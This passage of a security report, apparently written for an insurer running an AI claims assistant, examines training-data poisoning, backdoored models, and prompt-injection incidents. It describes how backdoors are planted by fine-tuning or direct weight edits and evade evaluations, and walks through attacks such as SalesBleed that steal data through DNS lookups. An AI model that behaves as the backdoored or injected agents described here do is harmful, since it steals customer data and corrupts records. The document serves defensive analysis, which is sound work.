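The propaganda study gives less reason for alarm about attacks through the web. After instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. A preference may be easier to remove than a backdoor because ordinary training text mentions the same names but almost never contains a secret trigger.

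The 2026 theory of pretraining poisoning found that sensitivity changes with model size. This result and the apparently conflicting one from Souly and colleagues can both be true, because the 2026 work measured damage to ordinary text from a given share of poison, while Souly and colleagues measured the response to a trigger after a given number of poisoned documents.

### Could 250 web pages take over the claims assistant?

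The study does not show that a stranger could take control of the insurer's assistant with 250 web pages, and its pretraining experiments are weaker evidence of that risk than the headline number suggests. However, some of its other results make the 40,000 letters look like an easier target.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues beyond that. This matters little for the insurer, whose letters-8b model has 8 billion. The amount of training data is a bigger concern, because publishers now often train models of this size on trillions of tokens, far more than the study's 260 billion, and nobody has tested whether 250 documents would still be enough. The fine-tuning results apply to the insurer's 40,000 letters without such extrapolation, since those experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and datasets both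 smaller and larger than the insurer's.

The pretraining backdoors made models produce gibberish or switch language. Gibberish in a draft letter would be a nuisance, but a handler would see it at once. An attacker would rather have the assistant approve a false claim or mail out someone's file. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly says that the result makes data-pipeline poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data. Anthropic also notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish.

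The Llama experiment is closer to what a dishonest contractor would want, because the trigger reversed a decision the model would otherwise have made. Changing a payment refusal to an approval is a similar reversal. Teaching the assistant to query the database and mail the results would probably be harder, and the letters contain no examples of tool use for a contractor to alter.

An attacker must also get the poison into the training set. Souly and colleagues put it there themselves, but a real publisher may filter its web data or remove duplicates. Anthropic considers access the main obstacle, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The contractor already has access to the training set for the insurer's letters. A customer might also get text into it by writing to the insurer, if the examples include customers' messages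 as well as the replies.

The backdoor then has to survive later training. Publishers normally follow pretraining with instruction and safety training. Such training removed the Pythia backdoor when it included corrective examples. Fine-tuning on the letters is usually the last stage, so no later training weakens its effects.

Finally, somebody has to supply the trigger. This would be difficult if only staff could use the model, but the claims assistant reads email from anyone. An attacker could put the trigger in an ordinary-looking claim, and the message would contain no instruction for a filter to catch. There is therefore much more reason to worry about the letters than about the base model's pretraining data, even though the study became known for its findings on pretraining.

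If a contractor altered 20 letters, comparing the contractor's copies with the originals in the claims system would be a far more effective way to find them than reading a random sample. Software can list every difference, even if staff don't know what the attack looks like. A sample of 500 letters would include at least one of the 20 only 22% of the time, and the reader would still have to recognise it. For a 95% chance of including one, staff would have to read about 5,600 letters.

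### Cheap backdoors in open-weight models

Someone may also have backdoored the insurer's base model before uploading it. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for less than $50. According to the developer slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the team ran the model through a coding agent. It behaved normally on every request until one trigger phrase appeared, and then it stole credentials.

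At that price, money is no real obstacle, but an attacker would still have to get someone to use the model. The fake OpenAI repository showed that a convincing name and inflated popularity can achieve this for a while. The damage would then depend on the agent's permissions.

Other experiments had similar results. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used adapters to put backdoors into five open-weight models of different designs. The models inserted malicious code into particular projects but behaved normally on all the other tasks he tested. The insurer should therefore be as careful with a downloaded adapter as with a complete model, even though the adapter is a smaller file.

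An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without any training. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described a technique called Lazarus, which edits a model's weights directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the researchers repurposed fewer than ten neurons that rarely become active, so that they recognise a trigger and make the model output an attacker's command. In one example the trigger was a change of date.

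Microsoft has not seen criminals use Lazarus. An attacker would need write access to the weight files, which an intruder on the insurer's file server would have. The insurer's own signature and hash checks would catch an edit to the weights unless the attacker made it before anyone signed the files.

### Why an ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor

An ordinary evaluation gives the model a set of test questions and checks the answers. A backdoor affects the result only if one of the questions happens to contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one in a million ordinary emails. An insurer that tested the assistant on 10,000 emails would have a chance of only about 1% of seeing it:

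1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

If all 10,000 answers were fine, the insurer could be reasonably confident that the assistant fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 emails of the same kind. This is useful for estimating accidental errors, but it gives very little assurance against an attacker, who knows the trigger and can put it in every email.

A model with a backdoor can perform normally on standard tests. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of a clean copy on eight standard benchmarks. Their poisoned Llama model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger but none of those without it. It also answered 75% of a set of school science questions correctly, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned without poison. The researchers suspect that the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied.

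Tests designed to find triggers are more useful. They might change the date, add odd phrases or vary the names of firms. The Llama backdoor also responded to about 7% of phrases that resembled its trigger, so a tester doesn't always have to guess the exact wording, but no practical number of tests can cover every possible phrase.

### Filtering the training data

A filter looks for suspicious examples before training. The gibberish in the 250-document study should be easy to catch, because a clean model would give it a very high perplexity, but a well-written letter that approves a false claim would have a normal perplexity and pass the filter. Souly and colleagues also note that checks for odd text can cause false alarms, since real data contains plenty of it.

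False alarms are easier to manage in a small dataset. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the insurer's letters would give staff 400 to read, perhaps a few days' work. For the publisher of a base model, 1% of the pretraining documents could be many millions.

CodeTracer, a tool from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas, is used after a model has produced harmful code. It summarises the unsafe behaviour, searches the training data for the 500 files with the most similar logic, and has a language model judge each one. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) reports that the researchers planted poisoned examples among more than a million Python files, and that CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples. Removing the files it identified brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Each case took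 about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar.

The tool's low false-alarm rate is less certain, because the three unsafe patterns in the test are also common in harmless code. If the harmless test files contained few examples of those patterns, the test would understate the rate. CodeTracer also helps only after somebody notices a bad output. The same approach could still suit the insurer, which could take one suspicious draft and search the 40,000 letters for others that reach the same decision in the same circumstances.

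### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the base model it supposedly came from. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights by small amounts, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few groups of weights, so it should stand out. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot unusual edits when asked to look for them, but says reliable detection requires the original weights.

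Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at the software company Exabeam, pointed out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that no published error rates support this advice. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who had designed an attack to evade it.

The comparison may also miss a backdoor learned through fine-tuning, which can change the weights broadly, as legitimate fine-tuning does. And if someone poisoned the original model's pretraining data, the insurer has no clean copy for comparison.

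Many open-weight models also differ from their originals for known reasons. According to *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Because such a model is expected to differ from its original, a second, malicious change could go unnoticed. The insurer doesn't need these models and should avoid them.

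### Searching for the trigger

Finding a backdoor is much easier if the defender knows the trigger. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, told The Biggish that it was unrealistic to assume that defenders know the trigger, or even know that the model has a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presents a scanner that needs neither piece of information.

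The scanner uses the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. It works roughly as follows:

1. It prompts the model to reproduce text it has memorised, which may include poisoned examples.
2. It looks in that text for phrases that could be triggers.
3. It puts the candidate phrases into prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It uses those reactions to judge whether the model has a backdoor.

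The Hacker News (2026) describes two effects of a backdoor trigger. The model's attention, the mechanism that relates words in the input to one another, concentrates on the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much less random. The drop in randomness should be largest when the backdoor always produces the same text, and smaller when it produces harmful letters in many different wordings.

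Microsoft tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, according to AI News (2026). *Sleeper agents*, a blog post about reproducing the method on another model, lists seven model types in the original research, with 270 million to about 14 billion parameters. The insurer's base model is within that range. The scanner needs the weight files, so it cannot check a model that the insurer can access only through a supplier's online service.

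A different detector, from November 2025, compares a model's answers with the expected answers and flags large differences. The Biggish reports that it was 92.5% accurate, raised no false alarms and caught 85% of backdoor cases. These figures are consistent if half the test cases involved a backdoor. Backdoors are far rarer in practice, so a false-alarm rate too low to show up in the test could still matter, as with the scanners for malicious files. The detector also missed 15% of the backdoor cases, which is too many for an insurer to treat a clean result as proof that a model has no backdoor.

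### Removing a backdoor

The obvious remedy for a backdoor is to retrain the model on clean data, but researchers disagree about how well this works. Souly and colleagues removed most of their backdoors, while a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. The results could differ because Hubinger and colleagues used larger models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, and a training method based on ratings. Souly and colleagues think that set-up may be more realistic than their own.

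Work on agents is newer still. A summary of *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the paper's 115 experiments as the first systematic study of whether defenders can remove backdoors from agents.

Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters without retraining them. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal signals while it runs. Adjustments made without knowledge of the trigger worked no better than random ones. Adjustments based on the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't normally know it. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Such damage would be a serious drawback for an assistant that drafts letters.

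If the insurer suspects that its letters were altered, it should discard the adapter, restore the letters from the claims system and train a new adapter on the unchanged base weights. This is more reliable than training the suspect adapter further, because the new adapter never learns from the altered letters. If the insurer suspects the base model instead, it should replace that model and train a new adapter for the replacement.

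## Records of what data trained a model

The insurer can restore altered letters or throw away a bad adapter only if it knows which letters it trained on and where they came from. Training-data provenance is the record of where each item came from, who has handled it and what they did to it.

### Four claims about a dataset

Somebody who calls a dataset "trusted" may be making any of four claims:

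- It came from the stated source.
- Nobody has changed it since a certain date.
- The organisation has permission to train on it.
- Its content is true.

Each claim about the data needs its own evidence. For the insurer's letters, an export log from the claims system shows the source, and a matching hash shows that nobody has changed the letters since the export. Permission to use them depends on contracts, copyright and data protection law. Checking whether a letter is true requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as an inspector's report on the burst pipe.

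Suppose a claims handler has a secret arrangement with a repair firm and knows that the insurer trains on its letters. Over a year she approves 20 inflated claims that name the firm and writes in each letter that an inspector confirmed the damage, although there was no inspection. The insurer exports the letters directly from the claims system, hashes them at once and has a sound legal basis for using them, but the adapter may still learn to approve payment when the firm's name appears. Comparing the training copies with the originals would not reveal the fraud, because the originals contain the same false statements.

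A dataset can also mislead even when every letter in it is accurate. If a contractor left out the refusals involving one repair firm, the model's only examples involving that firm would be approvals. A good record therefore lists what people removed as well as what they kept.

Official definitions sometimes combine the claims. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, CISA (the US civilian cyber security agency) and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance defines data integrity to cover both where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. It distinguishes truth more clearly, recommending content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, but warning that these alone are not enough to determine whether the content is "true".

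The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to have a lawful basis for training on personal data. In a two-year review of leading model developers, it found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contained personal data, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

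### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Many large image datasets, such as LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images themselves would be expensive or would raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset has to download whatever is at each address now, even if the maintainers collected the image in 2021.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can cheaply poison datasets of captioned web images. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can buy the name and replace the site's images. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new images with the original captions.

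The researchers examined ten datasets and ranked the expired domains by how many images each would give an attacker per dollar. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, the share would have been between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A table in the revised paper gives lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even on the day COYO-700M came out in 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the addresses.

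These purchases would have mattered only if people were still downloading the lists, so the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested whether so few images could change a model. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged. The resulting model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. A similar attack made a filter for sexual images flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time.

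The team found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Lists of addresses are mainly a problem for image models. A publisher of a text model such as letters-8b is more likely to use a snapshot, a copy of the text itself made on a certain date. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its English edition twice a month. Its software copies the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article just before. Volunteers may undo the edit soon afterwards, but the snapshot keeps it. Carlini and colleagues combined the error in these predictions with the time volunteers had taken to undo past edits, and estimated that an attacker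 could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. The estimate assumes that Wikipedia would not block the attacker's accounts, though it probably would during such a large campaign.

### What a content hash catches and what it rejects

Dataset publishers can defend against changed web content by publishing a hash of each image with its address. The download program hashes each image it receives and discards it if the result differs from the published hash. An attacker who buys an expired domain can then remove images from the dataset but cannot substitute new ones.

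Websites often change images for harmless reasons. They recompress, crop or resize them, or upload a sharper version, and any of these changes gives a different hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset for which they had the original images from 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. A strict hash check would therefore have discarded 62% of the images still online.

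A perceptual hash changes little when an image looks nearly the same, so a check based on one would keep most of the resized pictures. But it is a poor defence against attackers, who can construct a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets added ordinary hashes. Hashes only help if someone checks them. Two older collections of face photographs had included hashes for years, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection verified them.

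A matching hash also doesn't rule out poisoning that happened before the hash was computed. If an attacker edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot, every later copy of that snapshot will still match the published hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. By their estimate, volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would remove about four fifths of the bad edits that would otherwise remain.

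Hashes work much better for the insurer's letters than for web images. Nobody has a harmless reason to change a letter after it has gone to the customer, so the insurer should investigate a mismatch rather than just discard the file.

### The NSA and CISA guidance, applied to the letters

The guidance from the NSA and its partners covers three areas of risk. The first is the data supply chain, where data may arrive in bad condition or be altered later. The second is maliciously modified data, meaning deliberate poisoning, although that chapter also covers missing descriptions, statistical bias and duplicates. The third is data drift, where the data a system receives gradually becomes different from the data it learned from, for example when a new type of policy appears that none of the 40,000 letters mentions.

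The guidance also lists ten steps. For the claims assistant's letters they would mean roughly the following:

| Step | What the insurer would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Export the letters directly from the claims system and log every later change in a signed record that staff can add to but not edit |
| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transport | Hash each letter at export and check the hashes again before training |
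| 3. Sign revisions | Sign the originals, and have the contractor sign each cleaned version |
| 4. Use trusted infrastructure | Clean the letters and train the adapter on isolated machines that check every user and program |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Mark the letters as confidential, restrict who can open them, and treat the assistant's drafts the same way |
| 6. Encrypt | Encrypt the letters on disk and whenever they travel to or from the contractor |
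| 7. Store securely | Use storage whose encryption meets the US government standard FIPS 140-3 |
| 8. Protect privacy | Replace names, addresses and account numbers with realistic invented ones |
| 9. Delete securely | Wipe the contractor's and the training server's drives before anyone reuses them |
| 10. Keep assessing the risks | Review the whole process before training each new adapter |

Steps 6 to 9 mainly keep the letters confidential. They do little against poisoning by the contractor, who needs to read and change the letters to do the job. The first three steps and limits on who can edit the letters would protect the insurer most against poisoning.

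Step 8 could help by accident. If the insurer replaced repair firms' names as well as customers' names, and used a different invented name in each letter, the model could not learn to favour one real firm. An attacker could still choose another trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

The signed, append-only record in step 1 can conflict with data protection, because a customer may have the right to have a letter deleted. The guidance acknowledges that organisations may need to delete older material. The insurer could store the letters separately from the record of hashes, dates and approvals. It could then delete a letter but keep the record that the letter had been used, which it would need because the adapter may retain traces of the text.

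The 250-document study found that extra clean data gave little protection against poisoning in fine-tuning. This casts doubt on the guidance's advice, published five months earlier, to add clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples.

The guidance also proposes treating gradual changes in performance as a sign of drift and abrupt ones as a sign of an attack. This could work for an attack that damages every answer, but not for a backdoor that has not yet been triggered.

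### A record for one batch of letters

The insurer could divide its 40,000 letters into 16 batches of 2,500 and keep one record for each. A record for the seventh batch might look like this, with invented details and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 2,612 letters that claims handlers sent between January and June 2025, exported from the claims system by the data team | Source |
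| Date | Exported 9 February 2026, cleaned 16 February 2026 | Source |
| Consent basis | Legitimate interests, not consent. Written assessment of 2 February 2026. Privacy notice mentions training | Permission |
| Transformations | Removed 71 duplicates and 41 injury claims, leaving 2,500 (list attached). Replaced names of people and firms, addresses and claim numbers, using script version 1.4 with seed 7 | Source and changes |
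| Hash (SHA-256) | Before cleaning 4be1…90c7, after cleaning a37d…12fe | Changes |
| Content check | Approval rates compared by handler and by repair firm in the original letters. Two unusual results investigated | Truth, in part |
| Approver | Head of claims data, who took no part in preparing the batch, 20 February 2026 | Responsibility for the whole record |

The third field is usually called "consent basis", although consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. This insurer relies on legitimate interests, which means it must weigh its own need against the effect on customers. The Information Commissioner's Office found that developers making this kind of assessment often gave too little attention to the effect on individuals. The insurer removed injury claims because they contain medical details, for which the law sets stricter conditions.

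The two hashes are most useful if a script does all the cleaning. Unlike training, scripted cleaning is easy to repeat exactly. With the seed fixed, the script makes the same replacements every time, so anyone with the originals can rerun it and should get the second hash. If the contractor had slipped in one altered letter, the hashes would not match. If the contractor edits letters by hand, the insurer loses this check and has to compare the versions line by line.

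The content check is the only field that might expose the dishonest handler. Her 20 letters would match the claims system and the payment records, because the insurer did pay those claims. They would stand out because one handler had approved every claim that named a certain firm. If she had spread the approvals among several colleagues or included a few refusals, the check could easily miss her.

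Staff should fill in the record as they work. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that people build datasets through improvised decisions and later document them as a tidy sequence. Someone who writes the insurer's record from memory a month later may well leave out the unusual decision an investigator would most want to know about.

### The EU's public summary of training content

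The insurer cannot write such a record for letters-8b, because somebody else trained it. The insurer may be able to read a public summary instead. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. The requirement took effect in August 2025 and covers open-weight models, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

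The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that publishers fill in. It asks for:

- the publisher, the model and any existing model that it modifies
- the types of content, such as text or images, with the approximate amount of each and the latest date of collection
- the name of each large public dataset, with a link to it
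- whether the publisher used licensed or other private data, with a general description of private data that it did not license from rights holders
- the names of its web crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
- whether it trained on its users' data or on the output of other AI models, and which models those were
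- how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content

The Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and to protect trade secrets. It works less well as a security record. It has no fields for hashes, checks against poisoning or who approved the data. Its middle size band for text is wide, running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The publisher also does not have to give the exact mix of sources.

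The form can omit small sources. A publisher has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. A publisher that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave out the name of any dataset of up to 300 billion tokens, which is about 700,000 times the size of the poisoned data in the 250-document study. A cheap expired domain would also be unlikely to rank among the top 10% of domains.

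Two of the fields are still useful for security. The names of earlier models, and of models whose output the publisher trained on, can reveal an ancestor that the insurer would otherwise have to look for by comparing weights. The insurer could use the dataset names to check whether letters-8b was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned, but it would usually also need the dataset's version, which the form does not explicitly request.

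Orr goes further, arguing that the EU's rules and a similar California law reveal what is in a dataset but not why the developer chose it, and that nobody outside the large companies knows how their crawlers decide which pages to collect. Those selection criteria matter for security because a poisoned page must meet them to enter the dataset. Publishing them in full would also help attackers, much as a published list of web addresses shows them which domains to buy. The safest details to publish are the versions and hashes of datasets the publisher has already collected, since an attacker can no longer change those copies.

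### How good the published summaries are

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 for public summaries of training content under the EU AI Act. They found four, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the EU form but did not claim to be a summary under the Act.

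They scored each document on up to 242 points and gave important questions more weight. A sufficient answer earned 1, a partial one 0.5, and a poor or missing one 0. Transparency measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measured whether people could find, understand and act on it.

| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
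| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

In the Phi-4 file, the answer to whether Microsoft had used public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." The document deserves its low marks, but Microsoft released Phi-4 before August 2025, so its summary was probably not due until 2027.

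The grades measure how well a publisher filled in the form, not how much a buyer learns about the data. Bria AI, for example, could earn high marks with a short summary because it says it trained only on licensed data, and the form asks very little about such data. One researcher scored each document and another checked the score. They recorded no disagreements, but a checker who has seen the first score is less independent than someone scoring from scratch.

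*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) argues that if small open-source teams can write a good training-data summary, well-funded companies can too. The argument is convincing about the effort required, but large companies also face copyright lawsuits, which Orr says give them a reason to disclose less.

All six of the missing companies have since published summaries for at least some models. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, keeps a running list. By December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which it had graded 64:

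| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6, including GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8, including Claude Opus 5 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Google | 2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 3, including Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Mistral | 5, including Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | 2, including Grok 4.5 | C to C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 8, including Phi-4 | D to C+ | F to C |
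| Amazon | 1, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| NVIDIA | 2, both Nemotron | C+ to B | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 1, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The lab also listed 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none. They include OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and several of IBM's Granite models. The lab calls its analysis preliminary, and summaries can be very hard to find, so some of the missing ones may exist. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

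The most serious gaps for security are missing details about web data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reviewed the first 39 summaries and found that most publishers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. None listed the websites they had crawled, although the form asks for them. If someone discovered poisoned pages in one month's version of Common Crawl, the insurer could not tell from most of these summaries whether its model had been trained on them.

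The insurer can ask the publisher of letters-8b about its training data. The NSA and its partners advise buyers to seek a formal certification that the training data contained no known compromised data, and evidence that the publisher's filters work. Such a certificate has limited value because it covers only known problems, so an honest publisher could sign it without having discovered poisoned data. Dataset versions and hashes would be more useful, since the insurer could check them against any later warning. A publisher might give these to a paying customer in confidence, but someone who downloads a free model has little bargaining power. A detailed public summary of the training data is therefore a good reason to choose one publisher of free models over another.

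## Prompt injection through documents, email and records

Good training records don't protect a model from what it reads after it goes into service. A customer's email can contain instructions, and an insurer's claims assistant may carry them out using the company's database and mail tools, even if nobody has tampered with the model's weights.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

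The claims assistant's instructions and the customer's email reach the model in a single stream of tokens. The surrounding software separates the parts with markers, which are also tokens. The model has learned in training to give more weight to text after some markers than after others, but nothing enforces that weighting, and an attacker can put imitation markers in an email.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that current models do not usefully separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably fixes this.

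Even a person can't always tell which requests in an email an assistant should follow. A customer might write, "Please send the form to my new address." The handler wants the assistant to act on this, even though it comes from outside the company. But a fraudster could send the same sentence about somebody else's claim.

Programmers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a program pastes a user's text directly into a query, a user who types SQL can change what the query does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the user's text, and the database works out the query's structure before filling in the placeholder, so it can only treat the text as a value.

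Prompt injection and SQL injection both exploit a channel that carries commands and data together, but the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database can settle a query's structure in advance because SQL has a strict grammar. A program cannot use English grammar to find where the instructions end, and a model has no separate stage at which it reads commands. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent patch for prompt injection, but an organisation that equates the two attacks may wait for one.

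Narisetty and colleagues draw one useful lesson from SQL injection, an older attack that programmers overcame by changing how their programs built queries rather than by getting better at recognising malicious ones.

A planted instruction also stays in the model's input for the rest of the task, so the model reads it again at every step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools, such as email and banking, and some tool results contain planted instructions. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second and 5.9% with the third. The claims assistant normally reads the customer's email first, which is the worst order for security.

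### Direct and indirect injection

Attackers can inject instructions directly, by typing them, or indirectly, through content the assistant reads. A dishonest handler gains little from direct injection if the assistant can do only what the handler's own login allows. A stranger who sends an email starts with no access, so indirect injection is the more serious threat to the claims assistant. Direct injection matters more for a public chatbot.

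Some attacks don't fit neatly into either group. In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed RovoBlast, a flaw in Atlassian's AI assistant Rovo, which searches a firm's project files and connected services. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an attacker could write a link that filled Rovo's chat box with instructions. If a logged-in employee clicked the link, Rovo acted on the instructions as if the employee had typed them. It could then collect internal documents and use its web research tool to post them outside the company. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

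The instructions in RovoBlast arrived in the user's message, but the user had not written them. This is a problem for defences that trust everything in that message. A handler who pastes a paragraph from a customer's email into the chat box creates the same problem without clicking a link.

### SalesBleed and the three conditions for data theft

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce product adds agents that read those records and act on them. On 24 September 2026 the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, a way for a stranger to steal data through Agentforce without logging in and without anyone clicking anything. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the attack had four steps:

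1. The attacker filled in a Web-to-Lead form, a public form whose contents go straight into a company's customer records, and hid instructions in it.
2. An agent later processed the new record as part of its normal work.
3. The agent followed the hidden instructions and used its query tool to fetch details of other customers, such as company names and deal sizes.
4. The agent's output caused DNS lookups that carried the details to the attacker.

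Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. The lookup reaches a server that the name's owner controls, so if the name contains stolen data, the owner receives the data even if no page loads. Salesforce's Trusted URLs control removed unapproved links from agents' output, but Zenity's technique bypassed it.

A system is open to this kind of theft if it reads text from an attacker, can reach private data and can send data out, a combination Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta". SalesBleed needed all three, so removing any one would have prevented the theft.

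| Condition removed | How Salesforce's customer could remove it | Effect on SalesBleed | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Have a person check the text of each web form before the agent reads it | The hidden instructions never reach the agent | Use another route, such as email, or fool the checker |
| Access to sensitive data | Let the query tool return only the record that the agent is processing | The agent obeys but finds only what the attacker submitted | Mislead the employee who reads the agent's summary |
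| A way to send data out | Block every outside request that the agent's output can cause, including DNS lookups | The agent collects the data but the attacker never receives it | Have the agent change or delete records |

Zenity reported the flaws in June, and on 18 August Salesforce finished fixing the bypass of its link control, the route by which data could leave. Zenity points out that any agent that reads outside records, displays links or images and can query sensitive data "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place".

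In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on ForcedLeak, an earlier Salesforce exploit that also began with a Web-to-Lead form. The agent sent out customer data in a request for an image on an expired domain that the attacker controlled. Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, but SalesBleed got around that restriction a year later.

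Blocking the routes by which data can leave does not stop an attack meant to cause damage. Zenity describes an earlier attack on Salesforce, Prompt Mines, in which instructions submitted through a web form or email stayed in a customer record until the agent read them while answering an employee's question. The instructions could then make the agent corrupt records. The attack required only untrusted input and a tool that could make changes.

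The claims assistant is designed to read customers' email, query the claims database and send mail, so it meets all three conditions for theft. It can't do its job without reading customers' email, but the insurer can greatly narrow the other two conditions by restricting which claims the assistant's account can read and whom it can write to.

### ReLeak, and what Microsoft had fixed since EchoLeak

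The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. In 2025 the research group Aim Labs showed that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential data without the victim clicking anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, warned that other assistants that retrieve documents might have the same kind of weakness.

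EchoLeak sent data out through a web address on a Microsoft domain. Copilot's rules allowed that domain, so the employee's software contacted the address automatically, and the data went on to the attacker. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Willison noted in June that it had been fixed.

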